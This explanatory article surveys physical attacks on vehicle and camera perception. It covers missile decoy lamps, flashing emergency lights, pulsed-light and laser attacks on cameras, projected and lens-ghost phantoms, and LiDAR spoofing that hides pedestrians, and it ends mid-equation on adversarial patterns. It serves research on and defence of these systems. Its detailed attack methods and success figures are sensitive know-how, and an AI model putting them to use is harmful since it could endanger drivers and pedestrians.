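Shtora's lamps emit pulsed infrared light that resembles the missile's own. Suppose the missile has drifted two metres to the left. The launcher should steer it back to the right. But if the launcher's sensor has locked onto the lamp on the tank, which is almost exactly where the soldier is aiming, it measures hardly any error, so the launcher sends hardly any correction and the missile keeps drifting.

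This is a false signal, since the sensor still works but measures the position of the wrong light. The same lamp could dazzle the sensor if it were bright enough to drown out the missile's light, so one device can belong to both families, depending on distance and brightness. The rest of the system detects lasers pointed at the tank and fires smoke grenades to block the view, so it belongs to neither family.

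Imitating the signal takes less power than blinding the sensor, but it requires knowing the signal. Syrian engineers used 18 American TOW missiles obtained from rebels to develop a similar system called Sarab. A missile maker can respond by giving the tail light a distinctive pulse pattern or by choosing a guidance method that doesn't follow a tail light.

Guided missiles have destroyed several Shtora-equipped tanks in Syria and Ukraine, and recent versions of the Russian T-90 tank usually don't have the lamps. The lamps' failure rate can't be calculated from these facts, because nobody has published how many missiles the lamps diverted, whether they were on when the tanks were hit, or how many of the missiles were a type Shtora can deceive.

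### Emergency lights and driver assistance

The flashing lamps meant to make drivers notice police cars and ambulances can also make a detector less likely to report the vehicles. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated this effect in *PaniCar* after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged hit parked emergency vehicles.

Researchers fitted blue and red emergency lights to a white Honda Civic and recorded it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, first with the lights off and then on. They ran four widely used open-source detectors on the recording. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but fluctuated with them on and at times fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the same detector's score dropped from 0.98 with the lights off to 0.03 with them on.

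The researchers found similar fluctuations in recordings from a second car maker's camera, five cheap dashboard systems and a phone. To check the cause, they measured one of the lamps with a light meter and found that the confidence rose and fell at the same rate as the light, a little over once a second. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 20 metres in one cycle.

The car was never completely washed out, but light scattered in the lens changed its colours in the picture. The detectors had probably been trained on few such images. The team found that a standard collection of 100,000 driving images lacked emergency vehicles with their lights on at night.

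The effect depended on the lamp and on how dark it was. The researchers tried 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue lamp and seven from a blue and red one. With the blue lamp, one detector still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90 per cent of frames. With the blue and red lamp, about a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. In another test, the researchers used a phone to film a car from five metres away as daylight faded. The detector's lowest score was 0.95 in full daylight and 0.59 in darkness.

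Feldman and colleagues tested three programs that track an object from frame to frame, and none of them made up for the lost detections.

Existing software for removing lens flare didn't help either. The team tried four methods on night videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube. The average confidence of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 0.63 on the untreated videos to between 0.44 and 0.59 on the treated ones. These methods were designed to make pictures look better to people, which doesn't necessarily make objects easier to detect.

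The team's remedy, Caracetamol, removes flare with a model trained on emergency lights and passes the result to a copy of the detector retrained on such scenes. The original detector still processes the unaltered picture, so no earlier detection is lost. Average confidence rose from 0.63 to 0.81 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.50 to 0.71 for YOLOv3, but only from 0.49 to 0.56 for a third detector. Retraining alone brought Faster R-CNN to 0.80, so removing the flare added only 0.01. All these figures measure confidence in detected cars, so they do not show whether the retrained detectors also raise more false alarms.

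These findings do not establish what caused the Tesla crashes. The researchers had neither Tesla's detector nor footage of the accidents, and they acknowledge that driver distraction was a primary cause and that the role of the cars' radar also needs explaining. When they reported their findings, the US road safety agency replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency flashing lights. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

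The crashes were accidents, but an attacker could buy the same lamps. Feldman and colleagues describe how an attacker could leave a flashing lamp beside a road to disturb any passing car, or switch it on when a particular car approaches.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

In September 2026, Domeke and colleagues published an attack called FLASH, which uses pulses of light to disrupt how cameras merge exposures. Surprisingly, the added light can make the picture darker.

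Merging works properly only if the lighting stays the same from the first exposure to the last. One common method estimates the brightness of each point in the scene as

Ê = Σ wⱼ (Iⱼ / Δtⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

where Iⱼ is the value recorded in exposure j, Δtⱼ the length of that exposure, and wⱼ the weight that the software gives it. Dividing by the exposure time puts all the exposures on the same scale.

Suppose three exposures last 1, 4 and 16 milliseconds and record values of 10, 40 and 160 for a point on the truck. All three give 10 per millisecond. If a pulse of light then falls only within the longest exposure and raises its value from 160 to 240, that exposure gives 15 per millisecond. With equal weights, the merged estimate rises from 10 to about 12.

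The camera next compresses the merged image's brightness range to fit an ordinary screen, a step called tone mapping. If the merged image is brighter than it should be, tone mapping may darken the whole picture to compensate, leaving the truck darker than before.

The pulse can also darken the picture by saturating the longest exposure, which the software may then discard as unusable. At night, that exposure may be the only one that collected enough light from the truck, and the shorter ones contain little but noise.

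Longer exposures are more likely to catch a pulse, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly when each exposure begins. The attacker also doesn't need access to the camera or its software. But Domeke and colleagues could not inspect the software in the commercial cameras they tested, so they based these explanations on their analysis of merging in general.

### Eight camera platforms

The researchers tested seven cameras indoors, in low light, with a small commercial flashlight two metres away. They tested the eighth platform, a driver-assistance device called the comma 3X, in a parked car.

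Each of the seven cameras was tested under four conditions: no lamp, steady light, flashes at random frequencies, and FLASH. The steady light was as bright at the camera as the FLASH lamp. If FLASH worked only because it was bright, the steady light should have had the same effect, and if any flashing would work, the random flashes should have worked too.

A frame counted as severely darkened if it was at least 50 per cent darker than the matching control, and as extremely darkened if it was at least 80 per cent darker. The table gives the share of extremely darkened frames.

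| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes | Main response to FLASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Picture repeatedly goes dark |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | Brighter than under steady light, sometimes dark compared with random flashes |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% | Brighter |
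| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Brighter than under steady light, slightly darker than under random flashes |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% | Loss of contrast in parts of the picture |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no merging) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

The iPhone's picture alternated between very dark and very bright. Half of its frames were extremely dark compared with steady light, but its median frame was more than three times as bright as the control.

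Tests on the Wyze home security camera give the clearest evidence that timing matters. In one comparison, its picture had a median brightness of 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 81.5 under random flashes. Under FLASH, the median was 9.0, slightly darker than with no lamp.

The percentages measure how much pulsing the light changed the picture compared with other ways of lighting it, not how much of the original scene disappeared. For example, a Wyze frame with the normal brightness of the unlit room would already be 84 per cent darker than the steady-light figure, and would count as extremely darkened.

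In all 10 FLASH trials, the Wyze camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when visibility is poor. It switched on neither in any of the 10 trials with steady light or the 10 with random flashes.

The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera was not merging exposures, yet 27.0 per cent of its frames were severely darkened compared with steady light, and 30.3 per cent compared with random flashes. Pulsed light can therefore disturb a camera that doesn't merge exposures, perhaps through automatic exposure or by leaving stripes when the chip reads its rows one after another. Extreme darkening was much rarer on this camera than on the iPhone and the Wyze, which supports merging as the explanation for those two but doesn't prove it.

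Distance and room lighting limited the attack. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from about 61 grey levels at two metres to 13 at eight. This drop is smaller than the inverse-square law predicts, probably because the phone adjusts its pictures before saving them. In a separate series, brightness changed by about 60 levels in darkness but by only 6, in the opposite direction, at 27 lux, which is dimmer than most lit rooms. In the paper's simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and by day it stayed below about 8 per cent even at the closest range.

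### The parked car

The comma 3X runs OpenPilot, open-source software that can steer and brake a car. Domeke and colleagues kept the car stationary and placed the lamp three metres directly in front of the camera, a position they chose to favour the attack. The OpenPilot screen displayed a green path when nothing was in the way and a red, blocked path when an object was in front of the car, but under FLASH it displayed neither.

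The researchers also examined the recorded video, where the part of the picture containing a traffic cone was severely darkened in 23.0 per cent of frames. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8 per cent. But the cone's median brightness more than tripled, so it was usually too bright and only sometimes too dark. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter without any severe darkening, although glare and a dark band obscured other parts of the view.

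In the car tests, unlike the indoor ones, the lamp was off during the control trials, so the missing path might be a response to any strong light at that distance, not specifically to pulses. Domeke and colleagues do not claim that OpenPilot failed to detect an object or would have driven into one, because they did not observe its internal decisions and the car never moved. A car with radar or LiDAR might have detected the obstacle without the camera.

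### Rejecting the corrupted exposure

The researchers propose a defence that compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference before merging. It discards any exposure that differs too much and builds the picture from the others.

They tested it on simulated night scenes with three exposures, corrupting only the longest. It rejected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the brightness of the finished picture fell from 60.46 to 12.60 per cent.

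This was a laboratory program, not the firmware of a commercial camera, and the test conditions favoured it. The program can discard only one exposure, so an attack that corrupts two would defeat it. A harmless change, such as a room light coming on, might also make it discard a good exposure. It added about 109 milliseconds to each merged picture, though the researchers had not tried to make it fast. A camera recording 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each frame.

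Discarding the longest exposure also has a drawback at night, because the remaining exposures capture less light from the dark parts of the scene. A sensor that captures bright and dark areas at the same moment, such as the automotive type with two light-collecting areas in each pixel, avoids the timing gap that FLASH exploits. Domeke and colleagues also suggest randomly varying the exposure timing so that regular pulses no longer fall in the same place, but they have not tested this.

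## Light that makes a sensor see or lose objects

FLASH usually spoils a picture in an obvious way. A false signal, which security researchers usually call spoofing, leaves a picture that looks usable but shows something that is not in the scene or omits something that is.

The difference between missing an object and misreading it matters most when a machine acts on the image without human review. A driverless car that finds no traffic light where its map shows one can slow down as a precaution, but a car that reads a red light as green has no reason to.

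A false signal must also be the right strength. If the added light is too weak, it doesn't affect the model's output, and if it is too strong, it wipes out the object the attacker wanted the model to misread. Wei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between misleading the model and keeping the image intact.

### Coloured stripes from a rolling shutter

A rolling shutter exposes the rows of a picture in turn, so a short flash into the lens affects only the rows collecting light at that moment and leaves a stripe across the picture. The stripe stays at the same height if the flashes repeat in step with the camera's frames, and drifts up or down if they are slightly out of step.

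The number of rows that a flash marks is roughly

n = N (p + t) / T

where N is the number of rows in the picture, T the time the chip takes to start them all, p the length of the flash, and t the time for which each row collects light. Suppose a camera starts 1,000 rows over 20 milliseconds. In daylight, each row may collect light for only 1 millisecond, so a flash of 2 milliseconds marks 150 rows. At night, with an exposure of 14 milliseconds, the same flash marks 800 rows, which is most of the picture. Daylight therefore gives the attacker a narrower stripe, although the flash also has to compete with a brighter scene.

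A colour camera has a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, so a red laser mainly affects the pixels under red filters. If the laser is too weak to saturate the other pixels, it tints the image red but leaves the scene visible. In *Rolling Colors* (2022), Yan, Xu and colleagues used tinted stripes to make software read a green traffic light as red and a red one as green.

The software first finds a traffic light in the picture and then reads its colour, so the stripe has to disrupt the colour reading without preventing the software from finding the light. A stripe that covered much of the picture sharply lowered the detector's confidence, so the team used narrower ones. They used simulations to choose the laser's properties, then tested real lasers on five cameras and two open-source recognition programs.

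| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes on photographs, with the best stripe chosen for each traffic light | 18.2% | 34.4% |
| Real lasers and stationary cameras | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| Camera on a moving car, laser aimed by hand from 40 to 80 metres away | 42.1% | 18.0% |

Results for stationary cameras varied widely around the averages. Attacks on the most vulnerable camera, whose sensor the researchers believe Tesla used, succeeded 30 per cent of the time with red lights and 86 per cent with green ones. Many of the attacks that failed still kept the software from detecting any traffic light. This happened in about 35 per cent of the trials with red lights and 27 per cent of those with green lights.

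In the moving test, one researcher drove a car at up to 20 kilometres an hour in a closed field while another stood at the roadside and aimed the laser. The laser stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 trials, but the software read the wrong colour in only 25. When the team put the laser inside the car, which removed the problem of aiming, 23 of 27 trials succeeded. The team attributes the lower success rate from the roadside to unsteady aim.

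Red lights were harder to falsify than green ones in the stationary tests but easier in the moving test. The researchers don't explain the reversal, and each figure from the moving test is based on at most 50 trials, so the results don't establish which error is easier to cause.

To see how a car would respond, Yan and colleagues replayed their best results in a driving simulator running Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The simulated car reacted to a change of colour in less than half a second. In some runs it drove through a red light into other traffic, and in others it stopped in the middle of the junction. Because the team replayed only their best results, the simulation doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

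The attacker cannot see the camera's picture and so doesn't know which row is collecting light at a given moment. Whether the stripe lands on the traffic light is partly chance. Yan and colleagues suggest letting the stripe drift slowly so that it crosses the traffic light at some point, but it would also cross cars and lane markings, and the software might react to that.

An attacker can also light the object with a flickering lamp, without tampering with the camera. In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), Sayles and colleagues describe three limits of this method. The lamp can produce stripes in only a few translucent colours, long exposures blur the stripes together, and stripes that fall out of sync with the shutter may appear where they no longer mislead the model.

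### Images projected onto a surface

A projector can put a picture of a road sign on a wall, or the figure of a person on the road. The camera records the light accurately, but no real sign or person is there. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily change a pattern made of light, but not a printed one.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used a projector to attack driver-assistance systems with phantom images that appeared for only a split second. A driver who looks away briefly may miss such an image, but a camera that takes 30 frames a second records a half-second image about 15 times. Other researchers have projected patterns onto faces to mislead face recognition.

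A projector can add light to a surface but cannot remove any, so the dark parts of its picture can be no darker than the surface already is. A 3,000-lumen projector that spreads its light over two square metres of wall adds 1,500 lux. On a street lit at 10 lux, the bright parts of the picture receive about 150 times as much light as the dark parts. On an overcast day at 10,000 lux, they receive only 15 per cent more, and in direct sunlight at 100,000 lux, 1.5 per cent more. Doubling the width and height of the picture cuts the added light to a quarter. The attack therefore works best at night, in tunnels and in car parks.

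Projected light might also affect drones. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, includes a proposed attack on drones' optical-flow sensors. These sensors measure how a drone is moving by tracking the texture of the ground through successive images. If someone moves a strong pattern of light across the ground, the sensor may register this as the drone drifting, and the drone may fly off to correct for it.

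### Ghost images inside the lens

A projector aimed straight at a camera appears in the picture as a bright spot where the projector stands, so an attacker who wanted to cover a stop sign with a false image would have to put the projector in front of the sign. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) avoids this problem by using lens ghosts, the coloured shapes that often appear in photographs taken towards the sun. They form when a little of the light bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens before it reaches the chip.

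A ghost usually appears at a different place from its light source, which can even be outside the picture. For a given lens, Man and colleagues found that the lamp's image A, the centre of the picture O and the ghost G lie on one straight line, with

G = O − (A − O) / r

where r is a constant for that ghost. If r is 2 and the lamp's image is 400 pixels to the left of the centre, the ghost is 200 pixels to the right. An attacker who knows this can work out where to stand so that the ghost falls on the sign.

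A torch produces a ghost of one colour. A projector sends out many beams of different colours, and enough of them can enter the same ghost to form a small picture. Automatic exposure helps the attacker by darkening the rest of the scene, which makes the ghost stand out.

Man and colleagues used the method to make nonexistent objects appear and to change how software classified real ones. They tested three cameras, indoors and outdoors, with images from three collections. The success rate reached 100 per cent at short distances but fell sharply as the projector moved away.

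The number of points in the ghost's picture falls with the square of the distance, because the projector's beam widens and the small area of lens that feeds the ghost catches a smaller part of it. With the researchers' best arrangement, a ghost could hold a picture of 32 by 32 points at one metre. By the same rule, it could hold 16 by 16 at two metres and 8 by 8 at four, which might be enough for a red blob but not for lettering. The team therefore also computed adversarial patterns that a known model would misread even at low resolution.

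A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers four metres in about 0.3 seconds, and the ghost moves across the picture as the angle to the projector changes. A fixed camera, such as the one at the gate, is an easier target. Two years later, Yan and colleagues chose a laser, citing as one reason that earlier attacks had a range of only a few metres.

### Infrared light on road signs

People may notice a projected sign or a coloured beam, but they cannot see infrared light. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser onto a traffic sign. Some cameras for automated vehicles have no filter to block infrared light, so they record a bright patch on the sign that can make the software misclassify it.

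Aiming light at a road sign is easier than aiming it at a moving camera, because the sign stays still. In an early laboratory evaluation, this attack succeeded every time against stop signs and speed-limit signs. A laser aimed at a traffic light can have a similar effect, because the mirrors inside the signal scatter the beam.

The light is invisible to people at the scene, but a reviewer who looks at the recording sees the same patch that the software processes. The researchers also built a detection method based on the physical properties of the reflections, and it caught 96 per cent of the attacks. A camera that blocks infrared light is much harder to mislead in this way, and in sunshine the laser has to compete with the sun's infrared light.

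### False points in a LiDAR

If a LiDAR's pulse takes a time t to travel to an object and back, the distance is

d = c t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has come from an object 30 metres away, and each further nanosecond adds 15 centimetres. The LiDAR repeats the measurement in many directions and assembles the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of points on the surfaces around it.

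A basic LiDAR treats any suitable pulse as a reflection of its own. If a false pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the LiDAR records a point about 10 metres away in the direction it was measuring then. An attacker can move the point nearer or further by changing the delay.

In an early version of the attack, researchers recorded a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back late, which made the LiDAR report walls in the wrong places. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that such a relay cannot create an object closer than the attacker, because the pulse has to reach the attacker and travel back. To put a false obstacle just in front of a car, an attacker further away has to predict the LiDAR's next pulse and send the false return early. This is possible with older LiDARs because they scan in a fixed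 pattern.

A few false points are not enough to make lidar software detect a car. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers fed recorded false points into Baidu's Apollo software in several arrangements, and none made it report an obstacle. A real car seven metres away fills a much wider angle and returns many more points. Later work, including *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), therefore tried to arrange the points so that the model would detect a vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead. In Baidu's simulator, a false vehicle that close makes a fast-moving car brake hard.

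Zhang and colleagues think it is still difficult to create false objects within five metres against modern sensors and robust detectors. They consider a moving false object further away more practical. The car's software tracks the object, predicts that it will cross the car's path, and may brake hard even though no false point appeared close to the car.

False points can also mislead a machine about its own position. Many robots work out where they are by matching each new LiDAR scan to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) calculates where along a route this matching is most vulnerable to false points, and reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot during long-distance travel. A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), injects points that change over time and is meant to work in any environment.

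### Real objects that disappear

A LiDAR can also lose an object in front of it. A false pulse that is stronger than the real echo can replace that echo in the measurement. The attacker can then move the object's points far away, or so close to the LiDAR that they fall below its minimum distance and the system discards them. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used such a removal attack in *You Can't See Me* (2023). They tested it on a moving target, but only at speeds up to 5 kilometres an hour and from up to 10 metres away.

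That method also depends on predicting the LiDAR's pulses. A cruder method fires so many pulses at the LiDAR that a false one is likely to arrive during almost every measurement. The object's points then scatter to random distances, and the detector no longer recognises their shape. This resembles radio jamming, but it is still a false signal, because the LiDAR reports wrong distances rather than none.

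Newer LiDARs have two features that make such attacks harder. Many randomize the timing of their pulses, so an attacker cannot predict them well enough to place points in a chosen shape. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pairs of pulses with a varying gap and accepting only returns with the same gap. Manufacturers introduced both to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other.

Random timing does not protect a LiDAR against flooding, because the attacker does not need to predict when the sensor will fire. Fingerprinting does help, because a false pair of pulses has the right gap between them only by chance. Sato and colleagues found that ordinary flooding removed at most about 20 per cent of the points from two LiDARs with fingerprinting, the Hesai XT32 and AT128. It removed all the points in the target area from a third, the Livox Mid-360, whose fingerprinting they consider too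 simple.

The researchers then used partial knowledge of the scan to concentrate the attack's pulses on the moments when the LiDAR was measuring the target. This version removed at least 96 per cent of the points from both Hesai models in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. In a stationary outdoor test with the XT32, the detector missed a car 12 metres away 98 per cent of the time over 15 seconds. A more elaborate fingerprint would be harder to match but would need more pulses. Adding laser power for those pulses could endanger people's eyes, while dividing the existing power among them would shorten the LiDAR's range.

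Neither feature addresses mirrors, which *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines as another way to mislead a LiDAR. A mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulse to another surface and back. The LiDAR calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it records a point behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. Because the pulse is genuine, it returns with the correct timing and fingerprint.

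### A car at 60 kilometres an hour

Sato and colleagues list eight earlier physical tests of LiDAR attacks, none with a range over 15 metres or a vehicle travelling faster than 5 kilometres an hour. In their own test, on a private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof at up to 60 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety. The attack device stood 10 metres beyond the pedestrian. It located the LiDAR by its infrared pulses, turned automatically to follow it, and began the attack from about 110 metres away.

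The researchers tested ordinary flooding on a Livox Horizon and the adapted attack on a Hesai AT128. The table gives their results at 60 kilometres an hour. It also shows how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack, because a detector that often misses people anyway makes an attack look more successful than it is.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: found without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: found without attack |
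|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

In the Horizon results, the detector always found the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres without the attack and almost never with it. The researchers estimate that a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so a car at that speed that first detected the pedestrian 20 metres away would probably stop too late.

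The AT128 results are convincing only at longer distances. At 20 to 30 metres, the attack succeeded half the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without any attack. The researchers attribute the lower success rate at close range mainly to their device failing to pick up some of the LiDAR pulses it needed to time the adapted attack. They also tested each speed only four times.

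They also made an older LiDAR with a fixed scan pattern register a false wall. At 60 kilometres an hour, the LiDAR recorded an average of 1,016 false points when the wall was 20 to 30 metres ahead of the car, but 248 at 50 to 60 metres.

A person drove in all of these runs, so they tested only the LiDAR and the detector. To see how a driverless vehicle would respond, the team used a small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, again with the older LiDAR. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at about 5 kilometres an hour. In another run, at 15 kilometres an hour, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

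### Aiming, timing and daylight

Critics can object that these attacks work only in a laboratory, because in the field an attacker has to hit a small moving lens or sensor, match its timing and compete with sunlight.

Until recently, the difficulty of aiming at a moving car was a good reason to doubt these attacks. Yan and colleagues could keep a hand-aimed laser on a slow car's camera most of the time, but not steadily enough to make the software read the wrong colour in most trials. Sato and colleagues have largely solved this problem for LiDAR, at least on a straight, level road. Their device turned only from side to side, so a hill or a bumpy surface could make it miss. They also describe it as costly, which rules out only casual attackers.

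Timing remains a serious obstacle to some attacks. It leaves the position of a coloured stripe partly to chance, and the random pulse timing in newer LiDARs stops an attacker from adding a chosen false object to the point cloud. Random timing is a much weaker defence against hiding real objects, because flooding the sensor doesn't require matching individual pulses. But an object has to stay hidden for many frames in a row, while a false wall may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few.

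Daylight limits projectors, as the figures for the lit wall show, but it is less of a problem for lasers because they concentrate their light in a narrow beam and a single colour. Sato and colleagues ran their tests with the automated vehicle only at night, for safety reasons, but they also tried their tracking methods in sunshine. There, the simplest method briefly followed the sun's reflection on a street lamp instead of the LiDAR. A more elaborate version that compared several frames did not make this mistake.

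The objection is therefore too broad, but nobody has yet demonstrated the whole attack in question. The fast car had a human driver, and the vehicle that crashed was moving at walking pace and used an older LiDAR. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* and also identified limited real-world testing as a gap. They combined infrared and LiDAR attacks to mislead a car that compares data from its sensors, but only in simulation.

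Commercial robotaxis may also have protections that outsiders don't know about. Sato and colleagues informed companies that use LiDAR before publishing, and they expect that some have their own countermeasures. Throwing a rock would be a cheaper way to cause a crash than any of these attacks, but the researchers say an attacker might target the LiDAR to discredit the technology as well.

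## How a physical attack differs from changing the digital input

Lasers, lamps and projectors act on light before a sensor records it. Research on fooling vision models began with attacks that changed the pixel values in an existing image file. Most of the mathematics behind computed disguises comes from that research, but its success rates don't apply to a painted truck or a printed sticker.

### Changes too small to notice

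A digital input attack replaces an image x with

x′ = x + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here δ is the set of changes to the pixel values and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. The attacker looks for a δ that makes the model give a wrong answer while staying within this limit, which is meant to keep people from noticing the change. If grey values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, a pixel with a value of 100 can become anything from 96 to 104, and most people would see no difference. Some versions instead limit the overall size of the change or the number of pixels changed, as *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) explains.

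To find δ, the attacker can turn the training procedure around and shift the pixels to increase the model's error, instead of shifting its settings to reduce it. The simplest method does this in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J is the model's error when the right answer is y, and the sign of its gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether making a pixel brighter or darker increases that error. The method changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the error. Stronger methods take many smaller steps.

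Such small changes work because their effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by +0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results to get a score. If the attacker moves every pixel by two grey levels in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 20. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.2.

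Real detectors are far more complicated than this, but the example also shows that the attack depends on each change landing on the pixel the attacker computed it for. If the whole pattern shifts sideways by one pixel, and neighbouring multipliers are unrelated, it has no more effect than random noise.

### Access, knowledge and second chances

Someone who uploads a photograph to a website controls every pixel in it, so they can change the digital input without breaking into anything. To change the input from a camera at a factory gate, an attacker would first have to break into the camera or its network. They could then replay an old recording of the empty road, without having to compute any changes to the image.

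A physical attacker controls only part of the scene, and the camera determines how that part turns into pixels. The table compares a digital input attack with a computed disguise (an adversarial pattern on a real object) and with dazzle.

| | Digital input attack | Computed disguise | Dazzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The image file, or the connection between camera and model | The object | A clear line to the lens or, with some lamps, to the scene |
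| Control over pixels | Exact, anywhere in the image | Indirect, and only where the object appears | Very coarse |
| Knowledge of the model | The model, a substitute for it, or many test queries | Usually the same | None, though the type of sensor matters |
| Chances to retry | Thousands, on the attacker's own computer | Few on site, because each new pattern has to be made and mounted | Many, but usually without seeing the result |
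| Visibility | Usually too faint to see | Usually plain to an onlooker and a reviewer | Plain in the recording; infrared light is invisible at the scene |
| Traces left | An altered file and perhaps records of a break-in | The object itself, and sharp pictures of it | Spoiled frames, and nothing at the scene once the light has gone |

Dazzle requires no knowledge of the model because saturated pixels contain no information for any model to use. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates attacks on automated vehicles' sensors from attacks on their algorithms. False signals can belong to either group. Flooding a LiDAR with pulses requires knowledge only of the sensor, but Man and colleagues needed a model to compute the patterns for their low-resolution ghost images.

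Makers of commercial systems rarely publish their models, so an attacker can compute a pattern against a substitute, usually a public model trained for the same task, and hope that the real one makes the same mistake. Models trained on similar images often share errors, but the attacker can't tell in advance which ones. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of stickers on traffic signs, treats attacks without access to the target model as the more realistic case.

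Testing the pattern on the real system is slow. Wang's team needed more than two hours per car to try 14 signs three times each, because somebody had to hang each sign and drive the car back to the start. A program can test thousands of image files in that time.

### What gets lost between the file and the world

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images, photographed the prints and gave the photographs to a model, which still misclassified some of them. The paper introduced the destruction rate, the share of successful altered images that no longer cause a misclassification after such a treatment. According to decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* (2016), changes in brightness and contrast weakened the attack only a little, while random noise and JPEG compression weakened it more.

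A physical attack first loses strength in printing, because inks can't reproduce every colour that a screen can. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured this loss with patches for five objects, including a car, a cup and a stop sign. They used two standard attacks with default settings, a professional printer costing about $35,000 and a camera half a metre away. The average confidence of two detectors was 0.97 without a patch. It fell to 0.66 when the researchers inserted the patches into the image files, but only to 0.90 when they stuck printed patches on the objects.

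One detector's confidence score for a cup fell from 0.97 to 0.24 with the digital patch, but only to 0.58 with the printed one. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed the cup with the digital patch but still detected it with the printed one.

The team also compared the digital patches with photographs of the printed ones and found that 99.34 per cent of the pixels differed. That figure includes pixels that differed by only one grey level, so it is a poor measure of how much the colours changed. But the largest difference in each comparison averaged 221 levels out of 255, far above any limit meant to keep a change invisible.

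Even when nothing is printed, a camera records the same scene differently each time. Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds, and on average 78 per cent of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next.

Distance removes fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed decals on vehicle roofs seen from a drone. They calculate how many cells of the printed pattern fall within one pixel of the picture as

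ρ = R g / s

where R is the number of cells along one side of the decal, s the length of that side, and g the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a decal 2 metres wide with 256 cells along each side, and pixels that each cover 5.6 centimetres, ρ is about 7. The camera averages some 50 cells into each pixel, and the decal's 65,536 cells shrink to a picture of about 36 by 36 pixels. An attack that depends on differences between neighbouring cells can't survive this.

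A small change in scale can undo an attack. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) describes a picture of a cat that a model classified as a desktop computer. When the picture was enlarged by a factor of 1.002, the model classified it as a cat again. In a picture 300 pixels wide, that enlargement moves each edge by about a third of a pixel.

Faint changes can survive in controlled surroundings. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), researchers altered 500 unmarked ballot bubbles so that vote-counting models would misread them, then printed and scanned them. They judged changes of up to 16 grey levels out of 255 to be imperceptible on paper, and two of the models were still very susceptible at that level. Printing dots and slight misalignment in the scanner destroyed other attacks. However, a scanner holds the paper flat at a fixed distance under its own lamp, and none of these conditions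 applies to a truck approaching a gate.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard remedy is to prepare for the losses while computing the pattern. Athalye and his co-workers named the method expectation over transformation. Combined with a penalty for unprintable colours, it looks for the pattern p that minimises

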